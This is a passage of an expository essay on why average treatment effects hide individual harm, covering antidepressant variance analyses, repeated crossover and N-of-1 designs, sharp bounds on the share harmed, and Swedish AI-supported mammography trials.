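Antidepressants reduce depression scores by only about 2 points more than placebo on average. Many psychiatrists suspect that some patients benefit much more than this and others benefit little or not at all. In February 2020, Marta Maslej and colleagues reported in *JAMA Psychiatry* that outcomes varied more on antidepressants than on placebo. In 87 trials with 17,540 participants, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 14% higher with the drugs. An accompanying editorial welcomed the result as evidence for personalised treatment.

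Other researchers wrote to the journal to object, and it retracted the paper that June. In the retraction notice, as quoted by the advocacy website Mad in America, the editors called the use of this ratio "an incorrect analysis".

The trouble came from dividing by the mean. In the simulated sertraline trial, both groups have a standard deviation of 8, but their final averages are 12.5 and 14.5. The ratio of the coefficients of variation is therefore:

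(8 / 12.5) / (8 / 14.5) = 1.16

That is close to the published figure of 1.14, although the spreads are identical. The bias reverses if researchers analyse how much patients improved, because the drug group then has the higher mean. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, got a ratio of 0.82 that way. Patients on the drugs improved about 1.22 times as much as those on placebo, and 1 / 1.22 is 0.82. In both cases the ratio seems to reflect the average effect much more than any difference in spread. Dividing by the mean would make sense if the standard deviation rose in proportion to it, but Volkmann and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two.

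Maslej's team redid its analysis in *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants* (Maslej, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021), using a method that estimates this relationship from the data. Its results closely match those of the other two analyses. The three analyses draw on overlapping sets of trials, so they aren't independent confirmations.

| Analysis | Trials | Participants | Spread with drug ÷ spread with placebo | 95% interval |
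|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munkholm and colleagues, final scores | 222 in both analyses together | 61,144 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Munkholm and colleagues, improvement | as above | as above | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.02 |
| Volkmann and colleagues, improvement | 169 | 58,687 | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Maslej and colleagues, final scores | 91 | 18,965 | 1.02 | 0.99 to 1.05 |

The researchers still disagree about what their results imply. Munkholm and colleagues conclude that it may be most reasonable to assume the average effect applies to each patient. If effects varied, the variances would be equal only if the covariance were exactly minus half the variance of the effects, which they consider unlikely. Volkmann and colleagues also think a nearly constant effect is the simplest explanation. Maslej and colleagues say they can't rule out varying effects, and that their result is compatible with effects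 that have a standard deviation of up to 16.1 points.

Volkmann and colleagues calculated how much variation a ratio of 1.02, the top of their interval, would allow. That amount depends on the correlation between how much a patient would improve on placebo and how much the drug adds. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that the effects follow a bell curve with an average of 2 points.

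| Correlation | Largest SD of individual effects | Patients who gain more than 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.1% |
| −0.2 | 3.7 | 8.9% |
| −0.4 | 6.5 | 22.1% |
| −1 | 15.5 | 37.3% |

The trials do rule out one version of the psychiatrists' suspicion, that effects have a standard deviation of 6.5 points and are unrelated to improvement on placebo. If that were true, the ratio would be about 1.3, far outside every interval. The drugs could still do most for the patients who would have improved least on placebo.

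That possibility deserves more weight than Munkholm and colleagues give it. The trials only show that the spreads are equal to within a few per cent, so the covariance doesn't have to take an exact value. A negative correlation is also plausible, because a patient who would recover completely on placebo has no symptoms left for the drug to remove. Nobody knows whether this makes the correlation −0.1 or −0.4, and trials that measure each patient's response to only one treatment can't settle it.

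Even the smallest figure in the table would offer little reassurance about safety, because an effect can be nearly constant by this measure and still seriously harm one patient in 40. Suppose 2.4% of patients got 7.8 points worse and everybody else improved by about 2.2 points. The average benefit would still be 2 points, and the standard deviation of the effects would be about 1.5.

### Giving the same person both treatments, twice

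To learn more about individual effects, researchers can give each person both treatments in random order. This is a crossover trial. Suppose people write one text with an AI assistant and one without, and a grader marks both. Each person's difference in marks is the individual effect plus the noise in two texts, where noise means fluctuation and measurement error together:

Var(difference) = Var(effect) + 2 × Var(noise)

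If the assistant's effects have a variance of 16 across people and the noise in each text has a variance of 40, the differences between each person's two texts have a variance of 16 + 80 = 96. But if the assistant helped everyone equally and the noise variance were 48, the differences would also have a variance of 96, and some people would still appear to benefit and others to do worse. *Submitted for Your Consideration* makes this point about the standard two-period crossover, citing the statistician Stephen Senn.

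Senn's solution, which Munkholm and colleagues illustrate with a simulation, is to repeat the whole comparison. Each person now writes four texts, two with the assistant and two without, which gives two differences per person. The noise in one pair of texts is unrelated to the noise in the other, so only a lasting difference in response can make the two differences agree:

Cov(difference 1, difference 2) = Var(effect)

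In the example, the covariance between the two differences is 16 if effects vary and 0 if they are constant, so the repeated crossover identifies the variance that an ordinary trial cannot. Detecting it would take about 280 people, because the correlation between the differences would be only 16/96, or about 0.17. "Effect" here means the stable part of a person's response. If the assistant happens to help someone on Monday and hinder them on Tuesday, the repeated crossover correctly counts that change as noise.

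*The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* uses this design to compare blood-pressure drugs. Each patient takes four standard drugs one at a time, in random order, and then repeats two of them. Neither the patient nor the doctor knows which drug the patient is taking. Without the repeats, researchers couldn't tell whether a patient had done better on a drug because of the drug, the season or ordinary day-to-day variation.

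Learning how much effects vary across a group is much easier than learning one person's effect. In a single-person (N-of-1) trial, one person switches between treatments many times. With the noise above, a person's average difference after k pairs of texts has a noise variance of 80/k, so it takes 20 pairs, or 40 texts, to reduce the noise's standard deviation to 2 points.

With fewer repeats, researchers can combine a person's own results with everybody else's, as *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* explains. The weight on the person's own results is the variance of the effects divided by that variance plus the noise. After four pairs it is 16 / (16 + 20), or 0.44. Suppose the assistant raises marks by 5 points on average, but one writer's four differences average −3. The best estimate for that writer is:

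0.44 × (−3) + 0.56 × 5 ≈ 1.4

The writer did worse with the assistant, but it probably helps this writer a little, because four pairs of texts are too few to outweigh everyone else's results.

### Why AI products are hard to switch on and off

A crossover works only if the first treatment has worn off before the next begins. *Response heterogeneity* notes that repeated crossovers are rare because they are slow and expensive, and that psychological therapies may never wear off fully. The effects of many uses of AI may not either. For example, a pupil who learns fractions from a chatbot still knows them after switching to a textbook.

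Suppose a new tutor permanently raises every pupil's score by 6 points. Pupils who use it before the old tutor score 6 points higher in both periods, so their scores show no difference between tutors. Pupils who use the old tutor first show a difference of 6. An analyst who ignored the order would report an average effect of 3 points and conclude that only half of the pupils responded. Comparing only first-period scores would still give the right average effect, but that is an ordinary randomised comparison with one outcome per person.

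Practice also makes people better at using a system, and the system may change between periods. A company can hide from its users which of two similar models they have, but not whether they have an assistant at all.

Lasting harm is a harder limit. If somebody loses touch with reality during the first period, researchers can't return that person to the starting point and try the other chatbot. They also couldn't ethically offer the same chatbot again to see whether the crisis recurs. Repeated crossovers suit quick, reversible outcomes, such as how long a coding task takes or whether a user accepts a suggestion. They can't show who would have been spared a suicide attempt or who is slowly losing the ability to work unaided. (A prompt has no memory, so researchers can give it to both systems as often as they like.)

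### Differences between people and changes within a person

Studies that compare people with one another can also mislead about what happens within each person. Borsboom and colleagues imagine that coffee makes everyone who drinks it more neurotic, but that the people who drink the most were the least neurotic to begin with. Heavier coffee drinkers would then be less neurotic than lighter drinkers, even though coffee had made each of them more neurotic.

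The two kinds of analysis agree fully only if the population is ergodic, meaning that everyone follows the same laws and each person's statistical characteristics, such as the average, stay constant over time. Borsboom and colleagues think this almost never holds in psychology. If 20% of people have an IQ score above 115, ergodicity would require each person to score above 115 on 20% of occasions.

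The psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues tested the problem with simulated people who differed in how many underlying factors drove their measurements, from one to four. When they compared the people with one another, a one-factor model fitted well even though it was wrong for most of them. In another simulation, people's scores from the group model correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with scores from their own data over time.

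Real data show similar mismatches. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) examined six samples and found up to four times as much variance within individuals as between them. Fear and avoidance always rose together across people, but the link within individuals varied, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

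In the MIT and OpenAI trial of chatbot use, the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. There is reason to be cautious about this finding because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Lonely people may use it more often, and an extra hour might make any one of them more lonely, less lonely or neither.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more reliable. If researchers in the imaginary example randomly gave people coffee, they would find that it increased neuroticism, because the average effect is an average of changes within people. Random assignment gets the direction of the average effect right, but it doesn't make comparisons between heavy and light users in the same group reliable.

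### The reliability paradox

Even when researchers can measure each person's response, the tasks that give the clearest average effects may be poor measures of how people differ. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) gave about a hundred students well-known psychological tasks and repeated them three weeks later. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word is the name of a different colour. A large replication project found this effect in every attempt. But a student's slowdown in one session only moderately predicted their slowdown in the next, with a reliability of 0.60 in one study and 0.66 in another.

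The flanker task was less reliable. Students indicated the direction of an arrow while the arrows around it pointed the same way or the opposite way. The extra time they took when the arrows conflicted had a reliability of 0.40 in the first study and 0.57 in the second.

Hedge and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, a version of the reliability ratio from classical test theory:

reliability = Var(people) / [Var(people) + Var(error) + Var(sessions)]

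Here Var(sessions) is the variance from shifts that affect everyone, such as practice. The variance between people is in the numerator of this fraction but in the denominator of the t statistic. If everyone slows down by nearly the same amount, experimenters get a strong average effect but have little variation with which to rank individuals. In the first flanker study, the error in a student's score had a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. With a reliability of 0.40, this implies that the students' true scores had a standard deviation of only about 12 milliseconds.

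Subtraction lowers reliability further. The students' reaction times with matching and conflicting arrows had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between them had a reliability of only 0.40. Some students are quick and others slow in both conditions, and subtracting one time from the other removes that stable difference between students while keeping the error from both times. An individual effect estimated from a crossover is the same kind of difference. The correlation of 0.17 between two pairs of texts is the reliability of one pair as a measure of how much the assistant helps a particular writer.

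Some researchers have concluded that unreliable measures are harmless as long as one only compares groups. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, show that this is wrong. Random measurement error leaves the raw difference between a treatment group and a control group unchanged on average, but it widens the spread, so the difference in standard deviations shrinks:

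observed difference = true difference × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.40, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations appears as only 0.32, so a trial would need about 157 people per group instead of 63 to detect it.

Better tasks can ease the conflict. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned flanker and Stroop tasks that measure individual differences reliably in fewer than 100 trials each. Researchers who want to know whom an AI system helps or harms should check how consistently their outcome measure ranks the same people on two occasions. A task on which nearly everyone improves by a similar amount is well suited to demonstrating an average gain but makes it hard to find the people who respond differently.

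## The share of people harmed

The variance of individual effects is an awkward measure of danger, because large gains raise it as much as large losses. A more direct measure is the share harmed, the proportion of people who do worse with the new system than they would have done with the control. An experiment that gives each person only one of the two can't identify this share either, even with unlimited data. But it can put bounds on the share, and for some outcomes the bounds are narrow enough to be useful.

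Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines an A/B test in which half of the users in each group click. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of all users to click when they otherwise wouldn't have and stopped the other half from clicking. The table shows these two possibilities and one in between.

| What a user would do | No effect on anyone | In between | Complete reversal |
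|---|---|---|---|
| Click with either version | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Click only with the new version | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Click only with the old version | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Click with neither version | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Clicks in the old-version group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clicks in the new-version group | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a click is the good outcome, the share harmed is 0%, 25% or 50%, depending on the column. Adding users would only make the company more certain of the last two rows, which are the same in every column. A user who clicks with the old version belongs to either the first row or the third, and the experiment does not show which. Kallus concludes that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless'".

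With test scores, a difference in spread between groups can at least show that effects vary from person to person. Comparing spreads adds nothing when the outcome is yes or no, as it is here, because the variance then depends only on the rate.

### From two rates to a range

Suppose every outcome is either good or bad. Let a be the share of people who would have a good outcome with either system, g the share who would have one only with the new system, h the share who would have one only with the control, and b the share who would have a bad outcome with both. The share harmed is h. If p₀ and p₁ are the rates of good outcomes with the control and the new system, then:

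a + g + h + b = 1

p₀ = a + h

p₁ = a + g

The experiment provides p₀ and p₁, which leaves three equations with four unknowns. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives p₁ − p₀ = g − h, so the average effect is the share who gain minus the share harmed. The experiment identifies this difference but not either share.

The equations still limit h. Everyone harmed would have had a good outcome with the control, so h can't exceed p₀. They all have a bad outcome with the new system, so h can't exceed 1 − p₁ either. And since h = g + p₀ − p₁ and g is at least zero, h is at least p₀ − p₁. Putting these together:

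max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Both ends are attainable, so no analysis of the two rates alone could narrow the range. Statisticians call such bounds sharp.

If 90% of users have a good outcome with the old version and 92% with the new one, the share harmed is between 0% and 8%. Among a million users, the new version might have helped 20,000 and harmed nobody, or helped 100,000 and harmed 80,000. The share with a good outcome rises by two percentage points in both cases.

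For rare harms the range is much narrower, because the share harmed can't exceed the rate of bad outcomes in the new-system group. If an update doubles the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.14%, it must have harmed between 0.07% and 0.14% of all users. If the rate is 0.07% in both groups, the range is 0% to 0.07%, but among a billion users that could still mean anywhere from zero to 700,000 people.

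The range of possible shares harmed is far wider for numerical scores. Kallus extends the bounds to such scores, counting any drop as harm. Suppose pupils' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, and average 60 with an old tutor and 65 with a new one. Up to 80% of pupils could have lost marks, most of them only a little, while the other 20% gained a lot. Up to 45% could have lost more than 10 marks. It is therefore more informative to choose a bad outcome in advance, such as failing the test, and bound the share of pupils who fail because of the new tutor.

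Some researchers narrow the range with further assumptions. The strongest is that the new system harms nobody, which assumes the answer. Another is that a person's two potential outcomes are unrelated, at least among people with similar characteristics. With rates of 90% and 92%, and no characteristics recorded, this would make the share harmed exactly 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2%. A weaker assumption is that people who would do well with one system tend to do well with the other, which would make 7.2% the maximum share harmed.

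The milder assumption is often reasonable, but Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, object that data from an ordinary trial can't test assumptions of this kind. They credit Gadbury and colleagues (2004) with deriving the bounds for randomised trials without such assumptions.

### What covariates add

Information about users recorded before assignment, which statisticians call covariates, can narrow the range without such assumptions. Suppose the company in the example knows which users are beginners, and beginners make up 10% of the total. Their rate of good outcomes falls from 80% to 60% with the new version, while everyone else's rises from 91.1% to 95.6%.

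| Users | Share of all users | Good outcomes, old version | Good outcomes, new version | Least share harmed | Greatest share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 10% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Everybody else | 90% | 91.1% | 95.6% | 0% | 4.4% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 92% | 2% | 8% |

The overall rates are still 90% and 92%. But at least 20% of the beginners must have been worse off, and beginners are a tenth of users, so the new version harmed at least 2% of all users. Without the covariate, the company could not have ruled out that the new version harmed nobody.

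The upper limit is still 8%, because in both groups it equals the rate of bad outcomes with the new version, and those rates average 8%. To lower it, the company needs a covariate that identifies people who usually do badly whichever version they use. Suppose 5% of users have a good outcome only 10% of the time with the old version and 20% with the new one. They account for half of all the bad outcomes with the new version, but few of them can have been harmed, because few would have done well with the old version. With this covariate alone, the upper limit falls from 8% to 4.5%.

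Kallus proves that this procedure gives the sharp bounds for any set of covariates. Let X stand for a person's recorded characteristics, and p₀(X) and p₁(X) for the rates of good outcomes among people who share them. With E meaning the average over everybody, the bounds are:

E[max(0, p₀(X) − p₁(X))] ≤ share harmed ≤ E[min(p₀(X), 1 − p₁(X))]

In words, one applies the simple bounds to each set of similar people and then averages the results.

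A second theorem gives the conditions under which the two ends meet, so that the experiment identifies the share harmed. For a switch of everybody from the control to the new system, this happens if and only if, for almost every X:

Var(Y | X, control) = 0 or Var(Y | X, new system) = 0

This means that people with the same recorded characteristics must all have the same outcome under at least one of the systems. For instance, if every expert user would succeed with the old version, every expert who fails with the new one has been harmed by it. Recorded characteristics very rarely predict outcomes this well, and Kallus calls such cases degenerate.

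Even weak covariates can help show that a change harms some people. Kallus reanalysed an experiment in which unemployed people in France got standard benefits, publicly run job counselling or privately run counselling. A good outcome was finding work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling would slightly raise the average, so a government might well do it, especially to save money. The lower limit on the share harmed was zero without covariates, but with them both the estimated limit and the bottom of its confidence interval were above zero. The switch would therefore leave some people unemployed who would have found work through private counselling.

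The bounds don't identify those people. The lower limit comes from groups that lose on average, and finding such groups reliably is a separate problem. Once a company has found them, it can leave them on the old version. If the beginners in the example keep it, the update harms between 0% and 4% of all users. When every recorded group gets whichever version is better for it on average, the lower limit is zero, but the upper limit is almost always above zero.

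### Sorting people into four groups

Real trials often record dozens of covariates, and hardly any two participants match on all of them. An analyst then has to predict p₀(X) and p₁(X) with a statistical model, and errors in the predictions can make the bounds wrong. Liang and Wu simulated 1,000 trials of 500 people in which the true share harmed was 0.1%. When they calculated the bounds directly from the predictions of one type of model, the bounds excluded the true share in every trial.

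Their solution works because the sharp bounds require only two yes-or-no answers about each person. For the lower limit, the analyst needs to know whether people like this one do better with the control, meaning p₀(X) > p₁(X). For the upper limit, the analyst needs to know whether p₀(X) + p₁(X) is greater than 1, because that determines which of the two ceilings is lower. The two answers divide people into at most four groups, however many covariates there are.

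The analyst randomly splits the participants in half, trains a model on one half and uses it to sort the other half into the four groups. Within each group, the analyst counts the good outcomes with each treatment and applies the simple bounds, then averages the bounds across groups, weighted by group size. The analyst then swaps the two halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two resulting ranges to get the final one.

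The model is used only to sort people into groups. Chance decided who got which treatment within each group, so the counts give fair estimates of the rates even if the model sorted people badly. A poor model makes the range wider but doesn't invalidate it. In the simulation, the new method's range contained the true share 77% of the time and was off by about 0.1 percentage points on average. The estimated lower limit tends to be slightly too high because a group that does worse with the new treatment by luck counts as harmed, while one that does better by luck counts as zero. The limit is therefore best read alongside its confidence interval.

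Liang and Wu applied the method to a trial of HIV drugs. An outcome was good if the patient's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, had risen after about 20 weeks. The share of patients with a good outcome was 11.9 percentage points higher on zidovudine plus zalcitabine than on zidovudine alone. Without covariates, the share harmed could be anything from 0% to 43.6%. With the best-performing model, the range was 0.4% to 31.8%, but the lower limit was indistinguishable from zero after allowing for sampling error.

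The covariates removed about a quarter of the range, but nearly a third of the patients could still have been worse off on the better treatment. Some of those cases might be due to chance, since CD4 counts fluctuate and a patient whose count fell one week might have shown a rise the next.

### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

The same arithmetic applies to Sweden's MASAI trial, one of the largest medical trials of an AI system. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

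*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that sensitivity, the percentage of cancers caught, was 80.5% for the AI-supported readers (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% for the standard readers (68.9% to 78.3%). The other cancers were interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

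If the unit is a cancer and the good outcome is catching it at screening, p₀ is 0.738 and p₁ is 0.805:

lower limit = max(0, 0.738 − 0.805) = 0

upper limit = min(0.738, 1 − 0.805) = 0.195

Up to 19.5% of cancers could therefore be ones that standard reading would catch and AI-supported reading would miss. Allowing for sampling error, the figure could be as high as 23.6%. For it to reach 19.5%, AI-supported reading would also have to catch all of the 26.2% of cancers that standard reading would miss. That is hard to believe, because some tumours are so faint that both methods would miss them, but the two sensitivities don't rule it out.

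The calculation assumes that the cancers in the two groups are comparable, so that standard reading would have caught 73.8% of the AI group's cancers too. Random assignment makes the women comparable, but the calculation includes only cancers that somebody found. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), readers caught 338 of 420 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 of 355 among 52,872 women in the control group. If cancers were equally likely to be found in both groups, a gap as large as the one between 420 and 355 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

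A likely explanation is that AI-supported reading finds some cancers that would otherwise go undetected for more than two years. The trial's earlier paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), reported the 76 extra cancers caught at screening. The AI group later had only 11 fewer interval cancers than the control group. Some of the other 65 may have matched cancers found in the control group at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

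If the control group really had as many cancers as the AI group, standard reading caught about 63% of them instead of 74%. That makes AI-supported reading look even better, and the upper limit stays at 19.5% because it depends only on the AI group's misses. But hidden cancers can also make AI-supported reading look better than it is. It may have missed some slow-growing cancers that standard reading would have caught. Any that stayed hidden for two years aren't among the AI group's 420 cancers, so the 19.5% doesn't include them.

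Counting women with interval cancers, instead of counting cancers, avoids the assumption because random assignment covers every woman in the trial. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group, so AI-supported screening could have left at most 1.55 women per 1,000 with an interval cancer that they would have avoided under standard screening. The observed rates put the lower limit at zero. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the reduction as 0.21 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.70. The trial is therefore also compatible with an increase of up to 0.28 per 1,000, in which case the lower limit on the share of women harmed would equal that increase.

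The obvious covariates, age and breast density, don't narrow the limits. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across both. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, reports that sensitivity in extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hardest to see, was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. Because average sensitivity didn't fall in any of these groups, the lower limit stays at zero. The upper limit doesn't fall, because even in the densest breasts both methods caught more than half of the cancers.

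The one reported exception is in-situ cancer, which hasn't spread into surrounding tissue. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that sensitivity was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it. That difference is too small to prove harm. Cancer type also isn't a proper covariate, because doctors learn it only after the diagnosis, by which time an in-situ cancer that screening missed may have become invasive.

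### Reading the same images both ways

Reading a mammogram doesn't alter it, so researchers can have the same image read with and without AI and see where the readings disagree. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues did this for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital in the ScreenTrustCAD study, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023). Two radiologists and an AI system independently judged each mammogram. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for further tests. Doctors eventually diagnosed 269 cancers.

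At least one of the two radiologists had flagged 250 of these, so only the AI had flagged the other 19. The first radiologist or the AI had flagged 261, so only the second radiologist had flagged the other 8.

| Who reads the mammogram | Cancers flagged | Lost compared with two radiologists | Gained compared with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | – | – |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 8 | 19 |
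| The AI alone | 246 | 23 | 19 |

Replacing the second radiologist with the AI therefore gains 19 cancers and loses 8. The last row better illustrates what averages can hide. A randomised trial of the AI alone against two radiologists would probably have found nearly identical detection rates, yet 42 of these cancers were detected by only one of the two.

ScreenTrustCAD cannot show how many cancers all three readers missed, because only women with a flagged mammogram could go on to further tests. Every woman also benefited from all three readings, so there are no separate rates of interval cancer to compare. The radiologists who discussed the flagged cases could see the AI's markings, and knew when neither of their colleagues had found anything suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to dismiss cases that only the AI had flagged, which would make 19 an underestimate.

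*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares an AI system with radiologists on 454 known cancers in South Korean women who had previously had cancer in the other breast. Doctors also found cancers by ultrasound, MRI and other means, so the 454 include some that every mammogram reader missed.

| | Radiologists caught it | Radiologists missed it | Total |
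|---|---|---|---|
| AI caught it | 205 | 66 | 271 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 | 183 |
| Total | 243 | 211 | 454 |

The AI caught 59.7% of the cancers and the radiologists caught 53.5%. Given only those two percentages, the share of cancers that the radiologists caught and the AI missed could be anything from 0% to 40.3%. The paired readings show that it was 8.4%. It would have been 21.6% if the two sets of verdicts had been unrelated, so cancers that were hard for the radiologists tended to be hard for the AI too.

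This supports the milder assumption about potential outcomes, at least for mammograms. In the MASAI trial, that assumption would lower the upper limit from 19.5% to 14.4%, and the Korean figures suggest the true share is lower still. But the Korean study tested an AI working alone on an unusual group of patients, so its 8.4% isn't an estimate for Swedish screening.

The cancers that AI misses may also differ in type from the extra ones it finds. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a paired study of 15,356 German women, with software that, according to its manufacturer, has the same algorithm as MASAI's. Ordinary double reading found 105 of the 115 known cancers and the AI found 102. Of the ten that only the AI found, nine were invasive, and all nine had the profile of a relatively slow-growing type. The 13 it missed included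 four triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive and harder to treat.

The study included only 12 triple-negative cancers, of which the AI caught 8 and the average radiologist 10. In MASAI, the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types than the control group (43 against 59), perhaps because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. But a count of detections gained and lost treats all cancers as equal, which is part of the larger question of whether gains to some people can make up for harm to others.

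Researchers could narrow MASAI's range by adding paired readings to the trial. The AI group had 82 interval cancers. Pairs of radiologists could reread those women's original mammograms without AI, mixed with enough normal ones that they wouldn't know what to expect. The proportion they flagged would estimate how many of the 82 cancers standard reading would have caught. ecancer reports estimates that 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the previous mammogram. If that applied here, standard reading might have caught about 16 to 25 of them, or 4% to 6% of all the AI group's known cancers. These figures may be too high, because a tumour is easier to spot on an old image when the reader already knows where it is.

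## Whether gains to some can offset harm to others

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users have a good outcome with the current version, and the company is considering two updates. Update A changes nobody's outcome. Update B turns a bad outcome into a good one for 5% of users and a good outcome into a bad one for a different 5%. With either update, 90% of users still have a good outcome, so no randomised comparison could tell them apart. But among a million users, update B would leave 50,000 people worse off than with the current version.

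The argument against averages assumes that judgements of safety depend on individual effects. On that assumption, A must be safer than B. If the two are equally safe, it doesn't matter that an analyst can't tell them apart.

### The case for averages

A company that has to give everyone the same version must weigh B's benefit to some people against the harm it does to others. If the company gives equal weight to gains and losses of the same size, the net value of an update is g − h, the share of people who gain minus the share harmed. This equals the average effect, p₁ − p₀, which is zero for both updates.

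Someone who cares about more than the average, and gives extra weight to disasters or wants a smaller gap between the best-off and worst-off users, still needs only the distributions of outcomes in the two groups to decide. The econometricians Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge take this view. In a passage quoted in *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022), they write that the choice "should be governed by preferences of the policymaker over these distributions".

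If nobody knows before the release who will gain or lose from B, each user has a 90% chance of a good outcome with either update, so a user who considers only their own chances would have no reason to prefer A.

Unequal weights change the calculation. If the company counts a harm w times as heavily as an equal gain, the value of an update is:

g − wh = (p₁ − p₀) − (w − 1)h

When w is 1, the last term vanishes. With any other weight, the answer depends on h, which a trial can only bound.

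Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove a more general result about scoring decisions by what would also have happened to the same person under the options not chosen. Trial data can always settle which policy scores better only if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. When there are two options, any such score ranks policies exactly as an ordinary score based on actual outcomes would. A company that wants a rule a trial can settle therefore has to judge two versions by their actual outcomes. This limits what trials can measure, but it doesn't show that h is morally irrelevant.

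### The case for counting harm separately

The maxim "first, do no harm" puts a doctor's duty not to injure patients before the duty to help them. On this view, the 50,000 people harmed by update B have a complaint that users who would have done badly anyway don't have, because the company's decision caused the harm.

A duty of this kind makes the verdict depend on which version came first. If B were already the current version, going back to the old one would also help 5% of users and harm a different 5%. A company that counted harm double would refuse both changes and keep whichever version it had. Counting harm double may be a reasonable rule for doctors, but it is an odd way to decide which version of a product is safer.

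Some losses are also permanent. If an update makes someone lose an hour's work, a later update may make up for it, but nothing can make up for a suicide. That permanence is a good reason to give suicide a very bad score. It isn't enough to choose between A and B when the bad outcome is suicide, because the deaths B prevents are as permanent as the deaths it causes.

The lack of compensation is a stronger reason. Someone who has a painful operation gets the benefit as well as the pain, whereas the users who lose from B get nothing from the gains of strangers. The company can't compensate them if it doesn't know who they are. The unfairness grows if the losers are predictable. If a hundred updates each helped and harmed people at random, most users would end up with roughly as many gains as losses. But if every update harmed people prone to delusions, those users would lose every time and have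 good reason to reject B in advance. Kallus similarly objects that Imbens and Wooldridge's reasoning suits a policymaker choosing between lotteries, while a concern for equity is about the individuals.

Even a company that cares only about profit might prefer A, because customer turnover is costly and replacing one set of customers with a slightly larger one can be a net loss, as Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) point out in *Russian roulette*.

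### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the idea of counting harm separately into a formula. They start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. "Without it" needs a definite meaning, so they compare every action with one default, such as a placebo. If U measures how good a person's outcome is, then:

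harm = max(0, U with the default − U with the action)

benefit = max(0, U with the action − U with the default)

The average effect equals the average benefit minus the average harm. Richens and colleagues make a decision-maker averse to harm by subtracting λ times the average harm from the average effect. It then takes 1 + λ units of benefit to offset each unit of harm, so harm counts double when λ = 1.

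Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Cures 60%, has no effect on 40% | Cures 80%, kills 20% |
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients it saves | 30% | 40% |
| Patients it kills who would have lived | 0% | 10% |

The last two rows assume that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered anyway and patients who wouldn't. A trial would show the same survival rate for both treatments, but anyone with any aversion to harm would choose treatment 1. Because survival is equal, that choice leads to no extra deaths, and neither does choosing update A over update B.

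Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it for $80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade. It enlarges the investment if its aversion to risk is mild and cancels it if its aversion is strong. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers the owner's average return, because it distinguishes the losses it causes from those the market would have caused anyway.

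Richens and colleagues also apply the formula to doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. A dose somewhat lower than the one with the greatest average effect reduces expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. But the harm figure comes from a model of how the same patient would respond to different doses, and ordinary trials can't confirm that part of the model.

### More deaths in the name of doing no harm

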